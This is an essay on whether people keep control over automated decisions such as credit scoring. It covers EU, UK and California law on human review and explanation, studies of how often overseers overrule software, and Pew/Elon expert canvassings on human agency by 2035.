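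Automated tools are often more accurate than people, which weakens the case for protecting individual agency by law. In 2018, after pressure from residents, officials in Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was good at locating defective water pipes. They went back to choosing where to dig themselves and found far fewer. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases in which researchers estimated that using a model's forecasts instead of judges' decisions to choose whom to release could cut the rate of repeat offending from 20 to 10 percent. Huq acknowledges that a model's mistakes may fall more heavily on one race, but replies that human mistakes can do so too, and that there may be more of them. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more on human involvement as the stakes rise, despite considerable evidence that automation works well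 in high-stakes fields.

Huq also doubts that people have a strong interest in taking part for its own sake. American criminal defendants have a right to represent themselves, but most speak through a lawyer. He infers that the law mainly protects their choice of representative. He proposes a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the predicted behavior occurs. For example, about one in ten people given a 10 percent risk should go on to do what the model predicts.

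This standard could miss individual errors like the one in a case Huq himself retells. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. A model can be well calibrated across thousands of applicants and still mistake one Catherine Taylor for another, and the woman it wrongly flags may be the first to know. Letting her contest the result would not require a human to make every initial decision. Huq comes close to this position when he argues that a right to a human decision makes sense only as a right to human judgment after a machine has classified someone.

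The reply supports a right to contest a decision better than it supports a right to have a human involved. An AI agent that could check Taylor's records and correct the mistake would have served her better than an official who trusted the first result. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which would be a reason to want a human when someone asks for mercy or an exception to a rule. A factual error needs a reviewer, human or not, who can look at new evidence and reverse the decision. Reviewers can also overturn decisions that were right, so an agency that adds them should check whether they correct more mistakes than they make.

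### Who can afford to complain?

Girardi had the knowledge and standing to take a company to the Supreme Court. Someone who has just lost her housing assistance may have neither, and may be looking for somewhere to sleep. If a right works only for those who use it, people with the least time and money will benefit least. A company may even cite its complaints procedure as proof that it treats everyone fairly, when few people complain because few know how. Cohen herself has become a prominent critic of this approach, arguing in *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* (2021) that individuals who assert their rights one at a time, after the event, can't control systems that operate on a large scale.

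Defenders can make rights easier to use. Hildebrandt notes that European data protection law lets people authorise a non-profit to act for them. It can also compare cases, as the forty refused applicants did when they found a pattern by postcode that none of them could have seen alone. But somebody still has to notice a problem and come forward, so this does little to help the woman who never saw the advertisement for a cheap loan.

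Her remedy has to come from a public body that inspects systems without waiting for a complaint, and here the European Group on Ethics has the stronger case. An inspector could compare who sees the bank's offers with who would probably repay, and order the bank to change its practice for everyone. Taylor, by contrast, needs a right of her own to get the flag removed, because an inspector who examined the background checks as a whole might well find that they worked.

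## What existing law gives a person facing an automated decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refused loan applicant would start there, and Catherine Taylor could have turned to it if she had lived in the EU.

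### Article 22, condition by condition

Many disputes over Article 22 concern the word "solely", because the article does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that a company can't avoid the rule by giving a person a token role. Under the guidelines, whoever reviews the result must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, a clerk takes no real part in a refusal if the software prevents her from lending to an applicant with a low score. A clerk who may approve the loan but sees only the score is harder to classify, because she has the authority to change the result but lacks the other relevant data.

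A person refused a loan would find it easier to show a significant effect than the woman who never sees an advertisement for a cheap loan. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such an effect. The guidelines treat most targeted advertising as too minor to count, but allow exceptions, such as repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

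Even a solely automated decision with significant effects is lawful in three situations: when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

The bank would probably argue that it needs automation to offer contracts. That argument may be hard to make if it already employs clerks to read applications. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) explains that the availability of an equally effective human alternative can be relevant to whether automation was necessary. Consent may not help the bank much either, because a court may doubt that an applicant consented freely if the bank lends only to people who accept automated scoring.

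A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the bank relies instead on a law that authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. None of this entitles her to the loan, because a reviewer may consider her case properly and still refuse.

These rights apply only to solely automated decisions, so a bank that involves a clerk in the original decision may not have to offer a human review afterwards. An applicant refused by a model alone can insist that a person look at her case, but if a clerk read the model's score and signed the refusal, she has to show that the clerk's part was only a token one.

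### When the score is the decision

OQ faced a similar problem because SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay. It was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could use her rights over automated decisions against the lender but not against SCHUFA, which had the information she wanted.

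The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a company needs one of the three exceptions even if nobody has objected. A German provision on credit scoring might have supplied an exception. The Court expressed serious doubts that it was compatible with EU law, but left the question to the German court.

According to Timaite and Castelle, the Court moved agency from the lenders to SCHUFA. But the Court also relied on facts about the process, particularly how often low scores led to refusals. Someone who thinks only people act can also accept the ruling, because people at SCHUFA chose how to produce the scores and can answer for that choice.

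It is still unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. SCHUFA responded by saying that most of its customers considered the scores important but not usually decisive on their own. But a lender can rely strongly on a score without relying on it alone. A court could compare applicants with similar incomes and debts but different scores. If a lender refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, the court should give little weight to the lender's assurance that it considers other things.

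### What the scoring company has to explain

SCHUFA had also cited trade secrets when it refused to explain OQ's score in full. In February 2025, the Court addressed such refusals in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit information company. A mobile phone operator had refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check indicated that CK could not afford it.

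Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The company might comply by explaining how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result, which resembles the counterfactual explanations that Hildebrandt supports.

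A useful answer for the loan applicant might be that two unpaid telephone bills had lowered her score, and that she would have passed the bank's threshold without them. She could then check whether the bills were hers. If the company told her only that it considers "payment history and other factors," she would have nothing to check.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A country can't decide in advance that trade secrets always prevail. The applicant may never see the full model, but the company no longer makes the final decision about what she sees. SCHUFA announced in 2025 that it would introduce a new score based on twelve criteria that consumers could look up, which suggests that some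 companies may find it easier to build a simpler score than to explain a complicated one.

### A signature and the power behind it

The right to an explanation under Article 15 also depends mainly on whether the decision was solely automated, so it may depend largely on whether the clerk's signature reflects a real review. Turki describes a similar dispute, in which four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. In three of the four cases, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome.

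A court that asks for such proof is asking whether the reviewers had control, meaning that they could have changed the decision by choosing differently. It doesn't need to decide whether agency belongs to the reviewers, the software or both. But a company that expects to be asked about control can prepare better than Uber did.

Suppose the bank authorizes its clerk in writing to approve low-scoring applicants. It trains her for a day, shows her each applicant's income and debts beside the score, and records how long she has each file open. She has 80 files to finish by the evening and must write a page of reasons for every exception. At her annual review, her manager raises any exception that went wrong, but she gets no credit for those that turned out well, and nobody asks about the good customers she refused.

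The clerk formally has authority, competence and information, and her signature is evidence that a human took part. But the bank penalizes her for approving a low scorer. She may still have a little control, since she could accept the penalty. A clerk in slightly worse conditions, whose manager reverses every exception, would have no control but would send applicants the same letters.

For loans, EU law avoids this difficulty. A 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a clerk also takes part. The applicant can ask the lender for an explanation, express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The bank can't remove her right to a review by having a clerk sign the refusal. The directive gives no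 such rights to job applicants whom an automated system rejects.

### The AI Act

The EU added protections in 2024 with the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The Act mostly imposes duties on the companies that make or use the systems, rather than giving rights to the people affected.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a harmful way. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

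Article 5 does little for the refused applicant, because nobody manipulated her. It is more relevant to Irene and her AI adviser. If the adviser had deceived her into giving up her savings for a poor pension, the ban might apply. But her pension suited her, so a court might find no significant harm even if the adviser had deceived her into buying it. The ban protects people from harmful manipulation, which is narrower than protecting their autonomy.

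Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. Makers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Experiments on deference give some reason to doubt that awareness is enough to overcome this bias.

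Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This describes what the clerk needs better than a rule requiring only a human signature. But a bank could meet this requirement while arranging her work so that she hardly ever uses her authority, as in the example above.

Article 86 gives the person affected a direct right to ask an organisation to explain a significant decision. The right applies if the organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act and she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must tell her what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so she has this right even if a clerk signed off on the decision. Article 86 doesn't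 give her a right to contest the decision, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent explanation.

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The amendments to the AI Act are now law, but those to the GDPR are not.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 86. Its most important effect for the loan applicant is to delay the rules for high-risk systems. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is one of these uses. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices,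 the date is 2 August 2028. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

Many existing systems will remain exempt even after the later date. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market or in use before the rules begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without meeting the Act's oversight requirements. Banks often retrain their models on recent data, and courts may have to decide whether that counts as a significant change in design. But the makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

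It is harder to tell when Article 86 applies. The amendments postpone three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that the applicant cannot invoke Article 86 until December 2027, or ever if the bank's system is old. A court might reject this argument, since a bank can explain the main elements of a decision without a technical standard.

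Two smaller changes also affect oversight. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights will request documents about AI systems from the authority that supervises the market, which can obtain them from the company. These bodies can still ask the company directly where other laws give them that power.

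The regulation also adds protections. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies that merely make image generators are liable under these bans only if they intend such output, or if it is foreseeable and they lack adequate safeguards.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act overregulates, also criticizes the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls them more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time. That criticism is fair from the standpoint of a company that will eventually face much the same duties. But sixteen months without the oversight rules is a substantive change for someone who needs a loan in 2026.

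| EU rule | What it offers the loan applicant | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest a solely automated refusal | Applies, with an amendment under discussion |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of how the company used her data | Applies, with an amendment under discussion |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Protection from harmful manipulation | Applies |
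| AI Act, Article 14 | A scoring system that a person can oversee and override | Applies from 2 December 2027, but not to unchanged older systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation from the bank, even if a clerk took part | Uncertain until 2 December 2027 |

The GDPR proposal could matter more to the applicant than the delay to the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The three exceptions would remain, but companies could more easily rely on the one for contracts. According to Turki, the fact that a human could make the decision would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary. The bank could then automate all its refusals even if it had clerks who could decide the applications, though it would still have to let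 applicants contest the refusals.

Another amendment would give companies more room to refuse requests for personal data when someone wants the data for a purpose other than data protection. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposals to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used their right of access to find out how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec conclude that workers would find it harder to obtain such evidence. Their study shows what companies could argue under the new wording, but not how courts would respond. The loan applicant could have the same difficulty if she wanted her data for a discrimination suit against the bank.

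The Commission denies that it wants weaker protection and says it aims to preserve the same standards for fundamental rights, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Member states have been sceptical of parts of the proposal. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among governments no longer contained the change to Article 22.

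The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. Until the institutions adopt a final text, the original Article 22 still applies to the applicant.

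### Britain, California and the Council of Europe

Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to make most significant decisions automatically. The older restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

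A British applicant therefore has a weaker claim to keep a machine from making the first decision, but a similar claim to have a person review it. Huq finds a right to a human decision defensible only in a form close to this one. Its value depends heavily on the quality of the review, because the law no longer does much to limit which decisions people have to challenge. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that phrase covers. If a clerk's signature counted as meaningful involvement, a British applicant could lose the right to a review too.

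California is more specific about what a human has to do. Regulations from its privacy agency cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a decision to count as having human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology, and in many cases let people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

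The regulations list lending among the significant decisions, but they might do little for the refused applicant. California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what a bank collects from loan applicants. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act would help her more, because since the 1970s it has entitled applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. It applies whether a person, a model or both made the decision.

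The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI and human rights. Article 7 requires countries that join to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of an AI system. The treaty doesn't define individual autonomy, and a person could not easily use such a general duty against a bank. A more practical article requires measures to give people enough information to contest decisions that AI has made or "substantially informed", which would include the clerk's refusal.

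The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States have signed it. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and then binds only those that have ratified. Each country can either apply the treaty's duties to private companies or take other measures to deal with them. For the loan applicant, the treaty is mainly a reason for her government to pass or keep better laws.

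### How often reviews change anything

The best-known warning that such laws might not work comes from the policy scholar Ben Green, who in 2022 reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required officials to have discretion or contribute meaningfully to the decision. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected of them. He argued that the policies gave a false sense of security, helped governments justify using faulty systems, and let officials blame the person overseeing a system for failures that began with the decision to adopt it.

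Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would be able to examine both before the agency went ahead. His review predates AI agents that can explain a decision and answer objections, so some of the research he relied on concerned simpler tools. But his proposal does not depend on the technology, since an agency can also test whether its reviewers catch an AI agent's mistakes.

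Figures from Poland and Spain suggest that officials seldom overrule software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Campaigners attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of how supervisors would react. The government dropped the system in 2019. In Spain, a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that police kept a program's rating of the risk to domestic violence victims in about 95 percent of cases.

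A low rate of changes does not by itself show that reviewers lack control. If a program is right 99 times in a hundred, a careful clerk should rarely overrule it. The reasons the Polish clerks reported are more troubling than the rate, because someone who is short of time or afraid of her supervisor will also leave mistakes alone. A bank could test whether its clerks are really reviewing decisions by slipping files with known errors into their work, then checking how many errors they catch and whether managers let the corrections stand.

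It is harder to find out how often people use their rights, because companies don't have to report how many requests they receive under Article 22. American health insurance gives a rough comparison. The research organisation KFF found that in 2023 the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans wholly or partly refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against fewer than 12 percent of these refusals, but more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

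These insurers use both people and software, so the figures do not measure automated decisions specifically. People who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, and some succeeded because they supplied missing documents. Even so, more than a few of those who accepted a refusal probably had some chance of overturning it. The figures suggest that most people do not ask for a review, and that a review can greatly help those who do.

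A lender could reach more of the customers it wrongly refused by reviewing a random sample of refusals without waiting for complaints. If reviewers changed one in ten of those decisions, the lender would know that many customers who never complained had also received a wrong answer, and it could look for the cause.

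## How expert panels have framed control over decisions

Researchers have asked experts to predict whether people will still control decisions in 2035. Pew Research Center and Elon University in North Carolina ran a long series of these canvassings of experts together until 2023, and Elon has continued it since. The organisers invite experts instead of sampling them at random, so the percentages describe only the people who replied, not experts in general. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question, especially on a subject as contested as control.

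### Control in 2035

The canvassing that Krieger answered ran from 29 June to 8 August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public argument about chatbots began. Anderson and Rainie published the results in February 2023, after the release. The question for the 540 respondents was whether, by 2035, "smart machines, bots and systems powered by artificial intelligence" would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control of most" technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Fifty-six percent said no, and 44 percent said yes.

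Many people on both sides expected gains as well as losses. Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks better data will keep improving human decisions, while opaque systems reduce people's agency without their noticing. He expects the hard part to be telling which is happening in a particular case.

Respondents who said no often argued that companies and governments have little reason to give people control. Christopher Savage, an expert on regulation in Washington, accepts that a well-made system could help people make rational decisions in their own interest, but he suspects that most systems will come from organisations that want to steer those decisions. Alejandro Pisanty, a professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, expects business and government to cooperate and struggle over the technology, leaving citizens with very little influence.

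Others put more of the blame on users, who like convenience. Paul Jones recalls that people once learned to compose careful search queries. Now they shout a few words at a voice assistant and mostly accept what they get. They rarely override a search engine's defaults, though they could. Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of military technology, says studies show that people become lazy about monitoring automated systems and trust them too much.

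Many also thought the technology was too complicated for its users, and sometimes its makers, to control. Alan Mutter, a former Silicon Valley chief executive, points out that most people won't know who built a system, what data it relies on or whether anybody has manipulated it.

These explanations call for different remedies. If Savage is right, a clearer screen won't help much, because the company profits from steering its customers. If Jones is right, most customers would accept the default even if the company offered every option they might want. And if Mutter is right, even a company that wanted to hand over control would have trouble doing it.

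Many of the 44 percent argued that people and their tools have always developed in ways that benefit most people, with help from regulation, professional ethics and better digital skills. Rotenberg's prediction of strict legal standards for human oversight is one example. Four years later, the EU has enacted a duty of human oversight but has also postponed it.

Another argument was that companies will protect people's agency because they need to keep customers' trust and stay ahead of competitors. This argument applies better to Irene, who could take her savings to an adviser that answers questions, than to the woman who was refused a loan. The scoring company's customer is the bank, which may be satisfied with a score that the applicant can't influence.

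The question was about most decisions, and some of those who said yes qualified their answer heavily. They expected technology to give people more agency in some settings and less in others, depending on who owns it and what it is for.

### Designed, easily and most

Several words in the question are open to interpretation, so someone could expect the same future as the majority and still give a different answer.

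One of these is "designed". Suppose the bank's software has a large button for approving low-scoring applicants, but the clerk's manager reverses every approval. The clerk has no control, even though the designers provided for it. Users of Jones's search engine, by contrast, have control because they could change the settings, even if they never do. His evidence better supports the claim that people won't exercise control than the claim that designers will withhold it.

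The word "easily" makes it harder to answer yes. OQ challenged SCHUFA, but had to go to court to do so. An expert who expects people to have a right to appeal every important decision, but expects the appeals to be slow and tiring, should probably answer no.

Respondents can read "most" as a count of decisions, although some decisions matter far more than others. A woman might get a hundred film, recipe and route recommendations a month and be free to ignore them all, while a score determines whether she can buy a house. By count, she controls most of her technology-aided decisions. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist in Anderson and Rainie's collection, expects roughly the reverse. He thinks people will automate minor choices but will not entirely hand over decisions about life and health. If he is right, people may lose control of most decisions but keep control of the ones they care about.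 His view appears among the optimists, but a strict reading of the question might put it with the pessimists.

Even Lebkowsky's prediction that consequential decisions will not go "wholly" to AI systems could come true in a disappointing way. If a clerk signs a bank's refusal letter, the bank has not handed the decision wholly to a system.

The question also doesn't specify which humans are to have control. The phrase "relevant to their lives" suggests the people whom the decisions affect. But Jeremy Foote, a computational social scientist who answered yes, argues that human agency is "deeply involved" in algorithms because they carry out their designers' goals. He is right about the designers, though their agency doesn't help a loan applicant who wants something they did not. Matias, who thinks society will be asking which humans are in control, would see the designers' control as the problem.

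Accepting the question means accepting that individuals could control the decisions that affect them, which Krieger denied. Someone who agrees with Krieger should answer no, but without predicting any loss of control. Barry Chudakov, a futurist, comes close to this position when he calls people's belief that they are independent and in charge a "determined fantasy". The 56 percent who answered no may therefore include both people who fear that individuals are losing control and people who think individuals never had it. A follow-up question about whether individuals control such decisions now would have separated the two groups.

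### A second 56 percent

Other canvassings in the series, before and after this one, show how much the results depend on the question. In 2018, for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, Pew and Elon asked 979 experts to choose between two pictures of 2030. In the first, AI had enhanced people's capacities and left most of them better off. In the second, it had reduced their autonomy and agency so much that most were not better off. Sixty-three percent chose the first and 37 percent the second. Neither option fit the view of an expert who expected people to be richer and healthier but to decide less for themselves, a future many people would consider plausible.

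In January 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which now runs the canvassings, asked experts how AI would change people by 2035. On individual agency, 44 percent expected more negative change than positive, 29 percent the reverse, 16 percent a fairly equal mixture, and 8 percent little or no change.

The centre found that the largest group of these experts saw a "paradox of control", in which people believe that AI tools are improving their lives while the tools shape their decisions to suit someone else. Lior Zalmanson, a professor at Tel Aviv University, believes users imagine they are commanding perfect digital servants while they hand control over their choices to the companies, and sometimes the governments, that run the tools. If so, asking users whether they feel in control would be a poor way to measure how much control they have.

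Annette Markham, a professor at Utrecht University, worries more about ability than control. She expects people who hand over analysis to AI every day to get worse at processing information without help, through lack of practice. This could happen even if every tool worked as its user intended.

Garth Graham, a telecommunications consultant in Canada, believes people could share their thinking with AI and still be in charge. He imagines someone acting together with a trusted AI simulation of herself, as a form of extended cognition with joint responsibility for the results. Like Krieger, he accepts that agency can involve a partnership, but he insists that the individual must control it, and that corporations must not. Otto, in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, could say much the same about his notebook.

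*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on the latest canvassing, which ran from 26 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The centre invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 people answered at least one question. The invited experts were free to share the link, so some respondents may have been their acquaintances.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reports that 82 percent of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Asked to imagine life after that change, 19 percent thought AI would "influence, guide or control" nearly all human activity and decisions, and 37 percent thought it would do so for most of them. The combined share, 56 percent, was the same as in 2022.

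The 56 percent figures from 2022 and 2026 match by coincidence. In 2022, the 56 percent were predicting that designers would not let people easily control most technology-aided decisions. In 2026, the 56 percent were predicting how far AI's influence would spread, and people can be influenced and still have control. A navigation app influences a driver on every trip, but she can still turn left when it recommends turning right. An expert could consistently have said in 2022 that people would keep control and in 2026 that AI would influence nearly everything they do. The 2026 question also groups the app with a program that refuses loans, even though the app influences a decision and the loan program may control one.

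| When experts answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2018 | Whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030, or lessen autonomy so much that it would not | 63% better off, 37% not |
| June to August 2022 | Whether designers would let people easily control most technology-aided decisions by 2035 | 44% yes, 56% no |
| January 2025 | Whether AI would change individual agency for better or worse by 2035 | 29% mostly better, 44% mostly worse |
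| December 2025 to February 2026 | How much human activity AI would influence, guide or control once its role had grown | 56% most or nearly all |

The experts may have become more worried between 2018 and 2022, but the series cannot show this because the organisers did not repeat a question. The pessimistic shares, 37 percent in 2018 and 56 percent in 2022, were answers to different questions.

The executive summary of the 2026 results does not fully match the table of responses. In the summary, Anderson and Rainie write that 13 percent of respondents thought major change was 20 to 30 years away, but the option those respondents chose was "10 to 20 years". They also write that 33 percent expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's influence over their lives, and that 31 percent expected the reverse. In the table, these figures are 31 and 32 percent, with another 33 percent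 expecting equal amounts of both. The table is the safer source because it gives each answer option separately. Since these small differences change which view has the lead, it is fairer to say that the experts were evenly divided.

We couldn't tell from people's satisfaction whether they had kept their agency. Irene was content with her pension even though she couldn't question the adviser that recommended it. Many of the experts wrote that most people will accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need to adapt. If they are right, people could become more satisfied as they lose control over decisions.

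### Institutions first

According to Anderson and Rainie, the experts worried most in 2026 about the loss of human agency. They describe AI systems that choose what information people see and help decide who gets a job, a loan or a diagnosis. They fear that people will lose the ability to evaluate their options independently, contest outcomes and steer their own lives. A company could harm one of these abilities without affecting the others. For instance, a loan applicant might be unable to contest a bank's decision effectively even though nobody had interfered with her judgment or values.

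This finding comes from essays rather than a multiple-choice question, so it has no percentage. About 250 respondents wrote at least a sentence or two in reply to a prompt about what would make people and societies resilient. Anderson and Rainie read more than 300 pages of answers and asked language models to suggest the main themes. About a quarter of the essay writers who described their methods had also used a language model, most of them only somewhat. This does not make the worry less sincere, but other readers might have ranked the themes differently.

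The experts also meant very different things by a loss of agency. In the centre's list of essays, the chapter on human agency and autonomy includes Rehn's advice to build "deliberate friction" into the use of AI and an essay by David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, who thinks that preventing human extinction should take priority over other efforts. An anonymous computer scientist in the same chapter fears that each individual will keep making the short-sighted choice to rely on AI. People would then control their own choices but might still end up with a result that none of them wanted.

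Many of the experts called for an "institutions-first" approach, in which governments, companies, schools and communities change before anyone asks individuals to cope better. Fernando Barrio, a law professor in Britain, argues that AI moves uncertainty out of open disagreement between people and into technical systems that few can examine. He concludes that resilience has to become institutional, legal and collective, or it will be fragile and very unequal.

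Rotenberg took part again and focused on how people can contest decisions. He thinks individuals can't realistically detect bias, error or misuse in complex systems alone, so they need courts, regulators, ombudspersons and professional standards that treat automated decisions as a possible source of injustice. He also wants prohibitions where the people affected have no realistic way to resist. He had predicted in 2022 that high standards would come, and by 2026 he was arguing for particular ones. His argument is close to Cohen's complaint that rights people assert one at a time cannot control large systems.

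The proposals would do different things for someone like the loan applicant. Governments could require companies to make algorithmic decisions contestable and to submit systems to independent audits before releasing them. An audit might find a fault in the bank's model before the bank used it to assess her, while contestability would let her challenge the decision afterwards. Developers could add pauses that prompt the people overseeing a system to reflect. Evelyne Tauchnitz, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, defends such measures by arguing that some friction is protective. The clerk with 80 files due by evening would probably click through the pauses unless the bank also gave her fewer files.

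Most of these experts value institutions for what they can do for individuals. Andrea Lavazza, an Italian philosopher, wants people to "remain authors of their lives", a traditional description of individual autonomy. The AI researcher Marine Collins Ragnet takes a more collective view. She says her research suggests that resilience comes less from each person's digital skills than from communities that exercise agency together through structures they already have. This resembles the collective ability that Peter Levine described, but it doesn't commit her to Krieger's view.

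In the 2022 canvassing, a leading reason for pessimism was that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to protect people's agency, and Pisanty named both as obstacles. But in the 2026 canvassing, the experts asked governments and companies to take the lead. The two positions are compatible if some public bodies, such as courts and regulators, are independent enough to restrain the rest, which seems to be what Rotenberg has in mind. But the proposals depend on somebody making these bodies act, and on the institutions keeping control of their own systems, which some theorists doubt.

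Some experts did not accept the diagnosis. Adam Thierer, a technology policy expert, expects people to cope with AI as they have with earlier challenges and calls this "our finest moment". David Brin, a writer and futurist, thinks society already has a suitable tool in the rivalry that lets lawyers, businesses and scientists hold each other to account. He proposes extending that rivalry to AI systems. His idea also needs institutions, since lawyers check each other mainly because courts require them to.

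### What the public expects

Canvassings can't show whether experts in general are pessimistic, but surveys of random samples can measure public opinion. The Imagining the Digital Future Center commissioned such a survey of 1,005 American adults in July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. It covered twelve human capacities, including "individual agency, the ability to act independently in the world".

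| Expected change in individual agency by 2035 | Experts, January 2025 | US adults, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More negative than positive | 44% | 49% |
| More positive than negative | 29% | 11% |
| Fairly equal | 16% | 23% |
| Little or none | 8% | 6% |
| Don't know | Not reported | 12% |

The experts and the public differ little in how many expected mostly harm, but much more in how many expected mostly benefit. The public's "don't know" answers don't explain this gap, because even without them only about one American in eight expected agency to change mostly for the better. One possible reason is that the invited experts include people who build AI systems or advise companies on using them, and they may find it easier to imagine themselves among the people AI will make more capable.

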